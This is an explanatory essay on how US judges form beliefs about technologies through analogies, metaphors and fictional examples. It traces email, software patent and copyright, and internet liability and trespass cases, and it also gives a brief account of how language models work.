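# How courts form beliefs about AI capabilities through analogy and fiction

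## How does a judge come to believe something about a machine?

Before judges can apply the law to a dispute over a new technology, they usually have to work out what the technology is and what it can do. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, for example, was written in the eighteenth century. It protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches by the government, but does not mention email. To decide whether the police may read a suspect's emails without a warrant, a judge therefore needs to know where a message goes after it is sent, who can open it on the way, and whether people expect anyone to do so. The facts are harder to find for artificial intelligence (AI), including how far a program acts by itself and how much damage it could do.

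Most judges are generalists, and few trained as engineers. They tend to compare a new technology with something familiar, likening an email to a letter, a program to a book, and occasionally a real machine to one from a film or novel. A court's framing of a technology is the description it uses to decide the case, and that framing can introduce false beliefs into the ruling as well as true ones.

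### Where the facts come from

A trial judge's main source is the record, meaning the evidence and findings properly before the court. Lawyers build it from documents and testimony, including testimony from experts hired by one side, and each side may cross-examine the other's witnesses and reply. A judge who follows an earlier decision often adopts its account of how telephones or networks operate along with its legal rules. A judge may also accept a fact without proof, which is called judicial notice. Rule 201 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* permits this only for a fact "not subject to reasonable dispute", either because people in the court's territory generally know it or because anyone can check it in a source whose accuracy cannot reasonably be questioned. A party who asks in time has a right to be heard on the point.

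Judges also read about AI on their own. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US federal courts, sends them a *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*. Its fourth edition added guides to computer science and AI, including Baker and Hobart's *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In an earlier primer, *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence for Federal Judges*, Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt told judges that they "must understand how AI works", along with its risks and its effect on fact-finding. People and groups who are not parties to a case also submit written arguments, called amicus briefs.

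How closely a court has to check a fact depends on how the court uses it. In 1942 Kenneth Davis, a scholar of administrative law, coined the terms "adjudicative facts" and "legislative facts". Adjudicative facts concern the parties: who did what, where, when, how and with what motive. An example is the fact that a certain employer put a certain program on an office computer. Legislative facts are general facts about the world that a judge relies on in working out what the law is or ought to be. For example, the fact that email is easy to intercept becomes a legislative fact once a judge uses it to decide how much privacy email deserves in general.

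Rule 201 covers only adjudicative facts. The advisory committee that drafted it explained in its notes that legislative facts need not be indisputable, and that a judge who uses them need not make formal findings or give the parties special notice beyond the usual hearing and exchange of briefs. The committee adopted Edmund Morgan's older description, under which the judge "may make an independent search for persuasive data" or be content with what the parties have offered. A court can still ask for evidence, though Rule 201 doesn't require it to. In 1934 the Supreme Court sent a dispute over New York's milk law back to the lower court so that the parties could prove the economic conditions behind the law.

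Davis favored the loose treatment because he thought judge-made law would stop growing if judges could reason only from indisputable facts. The committee illustrated this with *Hawkins v. United States* (1958), in which the Supreme Court kept a rule against one spouse testifying for the prosecution against the other. The justices thought such testimony would probably destroy almost any marriage. Nobody had proved this, and the committee conceded that it was "scarcely" indisputable. Letting judges rely on such beliefs is easier to defend for marriage, which they know from experience, than for a technology that most of them know only as users.

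Both kinds of fact rest on background assumptions that nobody proves. Davis pointed out that when a witness to an accident says "car", everyone in the courtroom assumes an automobile with an engine and four rubber tires. No trial could begin if lawyers had to prove such things. People also bring background assumptions to the words "robot" and "AI", but they share far fewer of them, and some come from films.

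### Reasoning from case to case

General beliefs about a machine often enter a judgment through an analogy, an argument that a new case should be treated like an old one because the two share a feature that matters to the legal rule. Edward Levi gave the classic account in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning*, which first appeared in 1948. He called the basic pattern of legal thought "reasoning by example", in which the judge sees a similarity between two cases, states the rule of law inherent in the earlier one, and then applies that rule to the later one.

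*Analogical Reasoning* (Sunstein, 2021) gives a more recent version whose logic is easier to inspect. A known case A has features x, y and z. A new case B has x and y, plus a new feature q. The law treats A in a certain way, and some principle explains why. If that principle depends on what A and B share, the law should treat B the same way. Sunstein considers finding this principle the crucial step and the hardest. Any two things resemble each other in countless respects (an email and a shopping list both contain words), so without a principle a judge cannot tell whether x matters or whether q undermines the comparison.

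Schauer and Spellman (2017), in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, argued that the resemblance a person sees between two things depends on that person's knowledge, training and experience. They were answering sceptics who think judges use analogy to disguise lawmaking, but their point also applies to technology. A lawyer looks at a new program with legal categories in mind, and may see a different resemblance than an engineer would.

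### The letter and the postcard

Email is the standard example. The rule for paper mail dates to *Ex parte Jackson* (1878), in which the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished letters and sealed packages from newspapers, pamphlets and other matter that the sender leaves open to inspection. Officials need a warrant to open a sealed letter in the mail, just as they would to search papers in the sender's home, but they don't need one to look at open mail. A postcard would naturally count as open mail.

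A judge who compares an email to a letter can point out that the sender has entrusted a private message to a carrier, and apply the principle that handing a closed message to a carrier does not give up its privacy. The judge could instead compare it to a postcard, because whoever handles the message can read it, and apply the principle that nobody can reasonably expect privacy in what they leave exposed. Calo even wrote, in *Robots as Legal Metaphors*, that a judge's choice between the two "will dictate" how much Fourth Amendment protection email receives.

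In *United States v. Warshak*, decided in December 2010, a federal appeals court compared email to letters. Investigators of a fraud had compelled an internet provider, NuVox, to hand over about 27,000 emails belonging to the businessman Steven Warshak, without a warrant. The judges reasoned that the provider was "the functional equivalent of a post office or a telephone company", so the government needed a warrant. NuVox could read the messages and had reserved a contractual right to do so for some purposes, but the judges did not think this removed the protection. They noted that mail carriers can tear open an envelope, telephone operators could once listen in, and hotel maids enter guests' rooms, yet the law protects privacy in all these settings. They distinguished bank records, which the Supreme Court had left unprotected in 1976, because a bank receives its customers' information for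 its own use, while NuVox only carried messages to somebody else. They also said the answer might be different if a provider announced that it would "audit, inspect, and monitor" its customers' email.

Eight months earlier, a criminal court in New York City had compared email to a postcard. Prosecutors alleged that an employer, Andrew Klapper, had installed keystroke-recording software on an office computer, used it to capture an employee's password and opened the employee's personal email account. The charge was unauthorized use of a computer under state law, so the Fourth Amendment was not at issue. In *People v Klapper*, Judge Whiten (2010) dismissed the charge. The judge found that emails are "more akin to a postcard" because a passerby can easily view them, and because they travel through networks, firewalls and service providers and often remain on an employer's server.

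Both courts accepted that an email passes through intermediaries who can read it. Whiten thought this reduced the sender's privacy, but the appeal court disagreed because letters pass through many hands too. Their disagreement was therefore mostly about Sunstein's principle, and a better account of the engineering would not have settled it. Some of Whiten's factual statements were still doubtful. A mail server's operator or someone tapping the network can read an unencrypted email, but a person walking past cannot read it as they could a card on a hall table. Mail in a personal account with an outside provider is not normally stored on the employer's mail server either.

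Whiten wrote on a motion to dismiss, before any trial, and cited no technical source for this description. The appeal court in *Warshak* took its facts about communications from precedent, NuVox's terms of use on a public web page, and an amicus brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. EFF had argued in an earlier round of the case that stored email resembles a telephone call. In that round, a writer on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy expected the appeal court to avoid the constitutional question, because courts had almost never ruled on such challenges apart from a particular search. A panel answered it anyway in 2007, but the full court vacated the decision the next year because the dispute was not yet ripe for a court to decide.

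### Analogy, metaphor and two kinds of fiction

The comparison in *Warshak* was a full analogy because the judges named the shared feature and the rule that made it relevant. Many comparisons in judgments are only metaphors, which describe one thing in the words of another, as in "the model learns", often without any argument that the two are alike. Lawyers use metaphors constantly and mostly without harm. *Figurative Justice* (Bhattacharyya, Guha and Dutta, 2026) quotes the American judge Benjamin Cardozo's warning that metaphors, "starting as devices to liberate thought, … end often by enslaving it", and describes some that did cause harm. In one example, lawyers had described a landlord's right to end a lease as "security for rent". Courts then read the phrase literally into insolvency statutes and treated landlords as secured creditors, which the legislature had not intended.

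A fictional exemplar is a character, machine or event from a novel, film or series that a speaker uses as an example of a technology. The Terminator is one, and so is Big Brother, the all-seeing ruler in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Calo reports privacy scholar Daniel Solove's argument that Big Brother has come to dominate American privacy law and in some ways to limit it.

A legal fiction is a statement that everybody knows to be false but that the law adopts for convenience. For example, the law says that a company is a person so that the company can sign contracts. Problems start when people forget that the statement is only a convenience. Bhattacharyya and colleagues give the example of a court that first treats a company as if it were a person for the purpose of a contract, then grants it a right to privacy.

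Analogies, metaphors, film references and legal fictions differ in how their mistakes come to light. An opponent can attack an analogy by showing that the shared feature is missing or irrelevant. A metaphor or film reference may go unchallenged because it makes no claim definite enough to attack. Evidence cannot refute a legal fiction, because nobody believed it was true.

### When a comparison distorts a ruling

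A poor comparison does not always do damage. It distorts a ruling only when all of the following hold:

1. The framing implies something false about the technology.
2. The ruling relies on that false implication.
3. An accurate description would have changed the result.

"Result" here means the court's answer to the legal question, which can matter a lot even when it does not help the person who raised it. Warshak won the point about warrants, but the court refused to reverse the convictions on that ground because the investigators had relied in good faith on a statute that allowed what they did. After the ruling, investigators could no longer rely on that excuse.

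The postcard comparison in *Klapper* probably meets the test's first condition, because of the passerby, but it is doubtful that it meets the second. Susan Brenner, a law professor, wrote in *Postcards, Emails and Unauthorized Access* (2010), on the blog CYB3RCRIM3, that the passage was probably dictum, a remark not essential to the decision. Whiten dismissed the charge mainly because Klapper owned the computer and the prosecutors had not alleged that Klapper knew of any limit on using it. Those gaps would have remained under any description of email. However, the statute also covered a person who knowingly bypassed a security measure, and Whiten found no allegation of one, although the complaint stated that the software had recorded a password. A judge who pictured the account as a sealed envelope might have looked at that password differently. This is speculation, as judgments about the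 third condition tend to be. On balance, the postcard comparison seems to have been a bad one that did not decide the case. In *Warshak*, by contrast, much of the reasoning rested on the comparison with letters, but the judges dealt openly with the provider's access, and the comparison led them into no evident factual error.

### Language models and their many likenesses

Applying the test to AI requires an accurate description to compare with the court's. A large language model is a program that produces text using numerical values called weights, which its developers set by training it on a very large body of text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the program takes a stretch of text and calculates a probability for each token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows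 more probable, and the process repeats an enormous number of times. Developers usually train the model further on sample answers, and on ratings of its own answers by people or automatic checks, so that it follows instructions and solves problems. To reply to a user, the program calculates probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The weights ordinarily stay fixed during this process. Models can reproduce some passages of their training data closely or word for word, which researchers call memorization, although the weights are not a library of documents in the usual sense. An AI agent is a model that a developer has connected to tools, such as a web browser, and allowed to carry out a task in many steps with little supervision.

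Very different comparisons fit parts of this description. Matthijs Maas counted 55 of them in a review for the Institute for Law & AI, *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, and sorted them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what side effects it has. Each directs attention to some features and away from others:

| Comparison | What it brings forward |
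|---|---|
| Black box | Opacity and weak accountability; it can hide the human choices behind a system |
| Pattern-matcher ("autocomplete on steroids") | Bias, mimicry of intelligence, basic limits |
| Agent | Goals and incentives; the difficulty of making one party serve another's interests |
| Tool | Reliability and engineering |
| Animal | Some independent action without full human competence; who answers for harm |
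| Weapon | Human dignity, the laws of war, the spread of dangerous technology |

Some metaphors for AI conflict with each other. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* contrasts a "black box," which nobody can understand, with an "organism," whose development and workings scientists can study. For a language model, "pattern-matcher" fits the calculation of the next token and "agent" fits what the same model may do once it has tools, so a court that hears only one of these terms gets a true but partial account.

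Maas holds that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That seems right about the comparison itself, but the review also warns that an analogy can mislead by alleging characteristics "that do not actually exist", and those allegations can be false. In one of its examples, from lawsuits over AI image generators, the artists' side called the programs collage tools that keep compressed copies of the training pictures. Critics replied that the programs keep no such copies, and compared them instead to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. A court can test the claim about stored copies against evidence, even though whether "collage" is an apt word is a matter of taste and purpose.

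## What did courts compare software to?

Software fits several old legal categories at once. A program is a written text, it carries out a calculation, and it controls a machine. In the United States, each of these descriptions leads to a different rule. Nobody can patent a mathematical formula, so a judge who sees a program as mathematics will refuse a patent. A judge who sees it as part of a machine or an industrial process may allow one if the invention is new and not obvious. The patent owner can then stop rivals from using the same method, even if they write their own code. A program seen as a text falls under copyright, as a book does. Copyright requires no novelty and lasts much longer than a patent, but it covers only the author's expression, so others can use the underlying ideas and methods.

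### Patents: arithmetic, rubber and office equipment

*Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972) concerned a patent application for a method of converting numbers from binary-coded decimal to pure binary. In binary-coded decimal, each decimal digit becomes a group of four binary digits, so 53 is 0101 0011. In pure binary, 53 is 110101. Justice Douglas, citing an introductory book on computers, wrote for the Supreme Court that a digital computer does arithmetic "as a person would do it by head and hand". He pointed out that a person with a short table could do the conversion mentally. The method therefore looked like mathematics that a computer happened to carry out. The inventors had claimed it for any purpose, from running a train to searching law books, and the Court refused the patent because it would "wholly pre-empt" the formula.

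The comparison with mental arithmetic was loose, because the method rearranged the ordinary steps and one of the two disputed claims called for a shift register, a hardware component that holds and moves binary digits. But Douglas's main reason, that a patent would cover every use of the formula, did not depend on any resemblance between a computer and a person. He drew it from a nineteenth-century case in which the U.S. Supreme Court let Samuel Morse patent a telegraph process but refused him a claim to every way of printing at a distance by electromagnetism. Douglas left Congress to decide whether programs in general should be patentable, a policy matter on which he said the justices were "not competent to speak". Six years later, in *Parker v. Flook*, the Court explained that *Benson* had treated an algorithm like a law of nature.

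In *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981) the program helped to run a rubber press. Rubber has to cure in its mold for the right length of time, which depends on the temperature inside. The inventors had a computer take repeated temperature readings, recalculate the time with a well-known equation, and open the press at the right moment. McCree, Litvack and colleagues (1980), for the government, asked whether anyone could patent "a computer program that regulates the curing time" of rubber. The inventors' brief called the technology "chemical and mechanical, not mathematical". Justice Rehnquist, writing for the five justices who allowed the patent, described a process for curing rubber that uses a formula and a computer in several of its steps. The four dissenters thought that the only new thing in the application was a program. Nobody disputed what the press did, but the justices disagreed about how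 much of the curing process to include when describing the invention.

By *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court was treating the computer as ordinary office equipment and a program as an instruction to it. The patents covered using a third party to keep accounts and approve trades, which reduced the risk that only one side would pay. The justices unanimously held that this was an old commercial idea, and that adding the words "apply it with a computer" did not make it an invention. Knobbe Martens' *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank International*, a law firm's summary, quotes the Court's remark that the claims did not "purport to improve the functioning of the computer itself". A program's legal status depended on what it achieved, so one that did improve the computer might still qualify for a patent.

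### Copyright: a manual and a play

The comparison with books came mainly from Congress, which classed programs as "literary works" in the Copyright Act of 1976 and added a definition in 1980 on the advice of an expert commission. Oman (2020), a former head of the US Copyright Office, later told the Supreme Court that Congress had made this choice "after carefully studying the matter". Judges had to treat a program as a book, but the 1976 Act also denies copyright to any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", so they still had to decide how far to take the comparison.

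In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), the court compared an operating system to an instruction manual. Franklin Computer had copied Apple's operating system programs so that its ACE 100 could run software written for the Apple II. Its lawyers argued that an operating system is a process or a part of the machine, and that nobody reads the ones and zeros stored in a chip. Judge Sloviter replied that a manual in plain English does not become a process because it tells someone how to start a complicated machine. Apple owned its instructions, but anyone could write different instructions for the same job. According to Digital Law Online, a legal treatise, Apple had offered evidence that Franklin could have rewritten the programs. Unlike a manual, a program runs the machine without a human reader, but this difference mattered little because Franklin had copied the code itself.

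Elaine Whelan wrote Dentalab, a program that handled a dental laboratory's orders, invoices and accounts. Rand Jaslow, whose family owned the laboratory, later produced a similar program in another programming language. The case involved no claim that code had been copied. In *Whelan Associates Inc. v. Jaslow Dental Laboratory*, Becker (1986) reasoned that a writer can infringe the copyright in a play or book by taking its plot without its words. "By analogy to other literary works", a programmer could infringe by taking a program's structure.

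Becker then needed a way to separate a program's structure from its idea, which copyright does not protect. He relied on *Baker v. Selden* (1879), where the Supreme Court had held that the copyright in a book about bookkeeping did not cover the bookkeeping system or the blank forms needed to use it. From this he concluded that the idea of a useful work is the job it does, and that anything the job does not require is expression. Dentalab's purpose was to run a dental laboratory efficiently. Competing programs did the same job with different structures, so no particular structure was necessary, and Dentalab's was protected expression.

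This rule protected too much because a program has many purposes. Programmers divide a large task into smaller ones, write a module for each, and often divide those again. Dentalab, for example, had modules for taking orders, sending invoices and closing the month's accounts. Each module has its own function, and some ways of performing that function are much better than others. If the only "idea" is the purpose of the whole program, then every method the program uses to achieve that purpose counts as expression if there is another way to run a dental laboratory.

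Thomas Moore, Whelan's expert, testified that at the end of each month both programs worked out how long bills had gone unpaid, calculated service charges and printed a series of reports in nearly the same sequence. Whelan may have chosen some of that sequence freely, but some of it probably followed from bookkeeping, since a program has to know how old a debt is before it can charge for lateness. Moore also noted that both programs marked an order once they had invoiced it, so that the customer would not get a second bill, a sensible method that any competent programmer might use. Becker's test gave the court no reason to exclude such features before comparing the programs.

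Becker correctly explained program modules and stressed that their arrangement largely determines a program's efficiency. By that account, an efficient arrangement might well be necessary to a program whose purpose was efficient management. He conceded in a footnote that the purpose of some works is to do a job in a certain way, but said nothing in the record suggested that Dentalab's purpose was "anything so refined". *Idea, Process, or Protected Expression* (Englund, 1990) found a similar pattern more widely, with courts asking whether a defendant had taken an idea but seldom whether the defendant had taken a process.

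*Whelan* meets the first two conditions for distortion. The rule implied that a program has one idea and that the rest is authorship, which was false, and the ruling on structure relied on it. Whether *Whelan* meets the third condition depends on whether "the result" means the legal test or the verdict. An accurate description would have changed the test, because the court would have had to remove the methods and the choices that efficiency dictated before looking for copying. *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (Walker, 1992) adopted such a test with help from a court-appointed expert. *Whelan* therefore distorted the law, but it is harder to say whether Jaslow would have won under an accurate description. The verdict may still have been right, since the trial judge found that Jaslow had secretly obtained Dentalab's source code, and the defendants' expert had compared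 Jaslow's program mainly with the wrong version of Whelan's.

The comparison to a play was only partly to blame. Copyright judges had said since 1930 that a play, too, has ideas at many levels, from "young lovers from hostile families" down to the details of a scene. Becker kept the conclusion that plots deserve protection but left out the levels of ideas, which would have limited that protection.

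### Buttons, chapter titles and a robot

Lotus 1-2-3, a popular spreadsheet, had 469 commands, such as "Copy" and "Print", in more than 50 menus. Its competitor Borland wrote its own code but copied the command words and their arrangement, so that Lotus users could switch without learning new commands or rewriting their macros (saved sequences of commands). The trial judge found infringement because Lotus could have chosen other words, such as "Exit" instead of "Quit", and millions of other menus were possible.

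In the appeal, *Lotus Development Corp. v. Borland International Inc.*, Stahl (1995) thought these alternatives were irrelevant. He compared the commands to the buttons on a video recorder. People operate the recorder by pressing "Play" and the spreadsheet by choosing "Print", so he reasoned that the menu was a "method of operation" and could not be copyrighted. He acknowledged that a video recorder still works if its buttons have no labels, whereas Lotus 1-2-3 could not work without its command words, so he treated the words as the buttons themselves. The judges were less impressed by Borland's own comparison, a video in which the paper forms from *Baker v. Selden* dissolved into a Lotus screen, because they said Lotus was claiming the commands and not the ledger.

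Judge Boudin agreed with the outcome but worried about both sets of comparisons. Boudin, who as a lawyer had worked on the inventors' brief in *Benson*, wrote that applying copyright to programs was "like assembling a jigsaw puzzle whose pieces do not quite fit". A program does practical work, so protecting too much of it can stop other people from doing a task efficiently, while overprotecting a novel's plot only makes other novelists change their stories a little more. Boudin also compared the menu to the QWERTY keyboard, which typists keep using because they have learned it. He suggested that courts might leave the menu protected but excuse Borland's use of it. The Supreme Court split evenly on the case in 1996, which left Stahl's ruling in place.

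The same problem returned with Java, a programming language with a large library of ready-made functions. SCOTUSblog gives the example of a function called "max", which returns the larger of two numbers. A programmer types a short call, such as java.lang.Math.max(4, 10). A line of declaring code gives the function its name and its place in the library, and the implementing code does the comparison. For its Android phones, Google wrote its own implementing code but copied about 11,500 lines of declaring code so that programmers could keep using the calls they knew. Oracle, which had bought Java's maker, sued in 2010.

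Judge William Alsup, who presided over the first trial in 2012, wrote programs himself. One side issue was rangeCheck, a nine-line function that checks whether a range of positions fits inside a list. Alsup told Oracle's lawyer that he had written such code a hundred times, and that copying it could not have sped Google to market. Lawyers cannot cross-examine a judge about such experience, but Alsup described his in open court, where Oracle could answer. His experience helped him judge the value of the nine lines but did not decide the main question, on which he ruled that anyone may use a declaration because Java requires the identical line for the same call to work. Even Alsup explained the system with an analogy, comparing the collection to a library, its packages to shelves, its classes to books and its functions to how-to chapters.

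Oracle's side instead used books to draw attention to the choices that went into the declaring code. Somebody selected the names and arranged thousands of functions, and could have done it differently. Oracle's 2013 appeal brief imagined an author called Ann Droid who copies the chapter titles and topic sentences of a Harry Potter novel, paraphrases the rest and publishes it first. The appeal court ruled for Oracle in 2014 and observed that the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* is also just a string of short phrases. But programmers have to type the names in the declaring code to use the functions, and their existing programs won't work on a new platform that uses different names. Readers don't depend on chapter titles in this way. Google (2014) asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, and the justices declined.

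The Supreme Court took Google v. Oracle after a jury had found Google's copying to be fair use and the appeals court had reversed. At the argument in 2020, Chief Justice Roberts compared the copying to cracking a safe, and later compared the organization of the Java library to a restaurant menu that lists appetizers before desserts. In his 2021 majority opinion, Justice Breyer asked readers to imagine a robot that responds to a typed command by going to a certain filing cabinet, opening a certain drawer, taking out a recipe and handing it to a cook. The command stands for the programmer's call, the recipe for the implementing code and the cook for the computer. The analogy shows how declaring code connects a familiar command to the instructions that carry it out. It leaves out the person who designed the filing system, who was central to Oracle's account.

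Breyer's robot analogy does not meet the distortion test. It accurately describes what a call does, even though no machine literally walks to a cabinet, and the ruling didn't depend on anything false in it. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Supreme Court's Decision in Google v. Oracle* notes that the majority assumed copyright covered the declaring code. The majority found the copying fair largely because it let programmers use skills they already had, and a purely technical description would have supported the same reasoning. Ochoa, a law professor who had signed a brief for Google, wrote in *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Fair Use in Google-Oracle Software Battle* that the result follows Boudin's alternative in *Lotus*.

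The literary comparisons were more one-sided, but they probably did not distort the 2014 ruling either. The appeal judges knew that existing calls would fail if Google changed the names. They held that this was relevant to fair use, and that whether the code could be copyrighted depended on the choices open to Java's designers when they wrote it. Justice Thomas, dissenting in 2021 with Justice Alito, also understood how declaring code worked. He objected that the majority had skipped the question of whether the code could be copyrighted, and argued that Congress had protected both declaring and implementing code.

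## What did courts compare the internet to?

As people began using the internet, judges had to decide who was liable for what strangers wrote online, who could use someone else's server, and how much of a person's phone the police could search. They compared online services to bookstores and newspapers, servers to land, and phones to wallets.

### Bookstore or newspaper

Under libel law, a newspaper that prints a false and damaging claim is liable much as the writer is, because its editors choose what to print, but a bookstore is liable only if it knew or had reason to know what was in the book it sold. The Supreme Court justified this kind of limit in *Smith v. California*, a 1959 obscenity case, by reasoning that booksellers who had to answer for every page in stock would sell only what they had read.

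In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a company sued the online service CompuServe over a newsletter called Rumorville, which appeared in a forum run by an outside firm. Judge Peter Leisure called CompuServe "in essence an electronic, for-profit library". He wrote that it had no more control over the newsletter's contents than a bookstore or newsstand would, and that it could not feasibly check every publication it carried. CompuServe won without a trial. Mike Godwin welcomed the ruling in EFF's *The CompuServe Case* (1992), but remarked in passing that the reasoning did not extend to Prodigy, a rival service.

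In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), someone had posted messages on Prodigy's "Money Talk" board accusing the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Justice Stuart Ain of the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name, agreed with Leisure that such boards should generally be classed with bookstores and libraries. But Prodigy had advertised itself as a family service and had compared itself to a newspaper in the press. It used software to screen messages for offensive language, and its "Board Leaders" could delete messages that broke its guidelines. Ain held that this "conscious choice" made Prodigy a publisher.

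The comparison with a newspaper was weakest on the feature that mattered, review before publication. Editors read an article before they print it, while Prodigy's users posted 60,000 messages a day. Software that looks for offensive words cannot tell whether an accusation of fraud is true. Prodigy said it had stopped reviewing messages by hand long before these posts, but it gave the court no documents to prove it. Ain also discussed a case about local television stations that had relayed a CBS program. The stations had three hours to review the program, a contractual right to cut it and a history of occasionally censoring other programs, but the judge in that case thought constant monitoring was unrealistic and did not hold them responsible. Ain treated Prodigy differently because it had people whose job included removing messages.

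The newspaper comparison therefore implied more control than Prodigy had, and the ruling relied on that comparison. An accurate description might not have changed the result, because Ain knew how many messages there were and seems to have thought that a company selling itself as an edited service should bear an editor's risks.

Together the two rulings gave services a perverse incentive not to moderate. A service that removed nothing was fairly safe, but one that removed some posts became, as Quartz (2026) puts it, "liable for every message it failed to catch". Ain had considered this objection and answered, without citing evidence, that customers would pay more for a moderated service, which would cover the added risk. Stratton Oakmont dropped its $200 million suit that October and agreed not to oppose Prodigy's request to overturn the ruling, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom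 of the Press' *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995). Ain nevertheless let the ruling stand.

In February 1996 Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. It says that nobody may treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided, so a service is not liable for other people's libels the way a newspaper is. It also protects a service from liability for removing objectionable material in good faith. The lawmakers' report named *Stratton Oakmont* as a decision they meant to overrule. In 1997 a federal appeals court went further and held that a service keeps its immunity even after someone tells it about a libel, whereas a bookstore would lose its protection.

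### Facts before comparisons

Another part of the same Act made it a crime to put "indecent" or "patently offensive" material online where children could see it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and others sued. The government's most helpful precedent was a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court let regulators act against a radio station for broadcasting a comedian's obscenities in the afternoon, partly because radio comes into the home and a child may hear it by accident. How much that precedent helped the government depended on how people come across material on the internet.

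A panel of three federal judges in Philadelphia heard the case in 1996. One was Dolores Sloviter, who had compared an operating system to an instruction manual in *Apple v. Franklin*. The judges heard witnesses and watched live demonstrations of how people find material online. They made 410 findings of fact. Both sides had agreed on 356 of these, and the other 54 came from evidence in open court. The judges found that users seldom come across sexual material by accident, because reaching it takes a series of deliberate steps. They also found that most noncommercial speakers had no affordable way to check a visitor's age.

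In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court relied on these findings when it struck down the ban on indecent material. Justice Stevens used them to distinguish the radio case and explain why speakers could not simply keep children out. He also compared the web to a vast library and a sprawling mall, and its users to town criers and pamphleteers. But because he had the findings, the ruling did not depend on whether the web was really like a mall.

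Findings like these can go out of date. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages, and pointed out how much the internet had changed since the 1990s.

### The server as a place

People talk about the internet as a place when they say they "visit" a website or "enter" a chat room. This comparison matters in court because the law protects land more strictly than movable goods. A landowner can sue anyone who walks in uninvited, even if the visitor does no harm. The owner of movable goods, which lawyers call chattels, usually has to show some injury, such as damage or a substantial loss of use, to sue someone who merely meddles with them. In suits over servers, courts therefore often had to decide whether harmless electronic contact was enough for the owner to sue.

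The first cases to treat electronic signals as a trespass involved real burdens on equipment. In 1996 a California court applied trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone's personal property, to people whose automatic dialing had tied up a telephone company's lines. The next year a federal court in Ohio applied the same tort to spam, after CompuServe showed that bulk email was using up its disk space and processing power.

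*eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000) extended the doctrine further. Bidder's Edge let shoppers search over a hundred auction sites at once. To do this, it used a crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, which accessed eBay about 100,000 times a day. When eBay blocked 169 internet addresses, Bidder's Edge routed its requests through other computers. eBay's lawyers asked Judge Ronald Whyte, of the federal trial court for Northern California, to picture an army of 100,000 robots entering a store every day to check a competitor's prices.

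Whyte found this alarming analogy inappropriate and used evidence about server load to correct it. By eBay's own figures, the crawler accounted for between 1.11% and 1.53% of the load on eBay's listing servers. For the analogy to be accurate, he wrote, the robots would have to be fewer than two in every hundred customers, invisible, and in nobody's way.

Later in the opinion, however, Whyte compared eBay to a "brick and mortar auction house with limited seating capacity", which could keep its seats for bidders and turn robots away. The limited seating implied crowding, which he had just ruled out, since nothing suggested that the crawler had kept any bidder from bidding. The comparison helped him justify an injunction (a court order to stop), a standard remedy for trespass to land but one with little precedent for trespass to goods.

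The comparison to an auction house probably did not distort the ruling by itself, because Whyte had another reason for it. He expected that if he allowed this crawler, other companies would send their own until the site slowed down or failed. Expert declarations supported him, and Bidder's Edge did not seriously dispute that such an overload would do lasting harm. But he was predicting how businesses would behave, and nobody had yet seen it happen.

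The California Supreme Court limited the doctrine in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six emails criticizing the company to as many as 35,000 employee addresses over 21 months. The emails did not damage or slow Intel's computers, and Hamidi did not breach any security to send them. Intel complained that the emails distracted its staff. Richard Epstein, a law professor writing for industry groups, urged the court to treat servers like land, so that any unauthorized contact would be a trespass.

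The court refused, by four votes to three, to treat Intel's servers as land. Justice Werdegar's majority opinion observed that people who call the internet "cyberspace" also call it the "Net", which suggests a fisherman's equipment. "Metaphor is a two-edged sword," she wrote. Even treating the servers as land would not have helped Intel, because California law does not count electromagnetic signals as a trespass to land unless they do physical damage. To win on that theory, Intel would also have had to describe the signals as tiny messengers running through the "hallways" of its computers.

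Werdegar also listed the things that Justice Brown, who dissented, had compared to Intel's email system, including a car, a toothbrush, a head of livestock and a mooring buoy. Werdegar thought these comparisons obscured the "plain fact" that the case was about communications equipment. She compared the system to a mailbox, which is not injured by an unpleasant letter, though the letter may upset the person who reads it. The mailbox is a closer match than the toothbrush because, like the email system, it did its job and the harm came from the message.

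A FindLaw commentary defended the place comparison. It argued that if all of Intel's employees had worked from home, the network would have been their only office, and that sneaking into an office to leave flyers is trespassing. But "sneaking" is a poor description of what Hamidi did, because he had used only the part of the network that Intel left open to outsiders.

Legal scholars were debating the same metaphor. Dan Hunter argued in 2003 that people cannot easily stop thinking of the internet as a place, and that judges who think of it that way tend to divide it into private plots. If enough owners can each refuse access, everyone else uses the network less than they should, a problem Hunter called a digital anticommons. Mark Lemley shared the worry but doubted that the internet is much like a place. Nobody is physically inside a website, and many people can use one at once without getting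 in each other's way. Real places also include public streets and parks, so even a judge who accepts the metaphor need not conclude that every owner may exclude everyone. In a brief for a group of professors in *Hamidi*, Lemley warned that under Epstein's rule internet users would need permission from the owner of every server their messages might pass through.

Orin Kerr, also writing in 2003, explained why both sides could think they were describing the facts. From the inside, as a user experiences it, Bidder's Edge went into eBay's auction house and looked around, while an engineer viewing it from the outside would say that one computer sent requests to another, which sent back data. Both accounts are true, but they suggest different legal rules, and Kerr complained that judges often choose one without noticing that they have a choice. By this reasoning, the place metaphor is false only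 when it implies physical features that the network lacks, such as a shortage of seats. Courts now face the same choice in suits over AI agents that access websites for their users.

### The phone as a container

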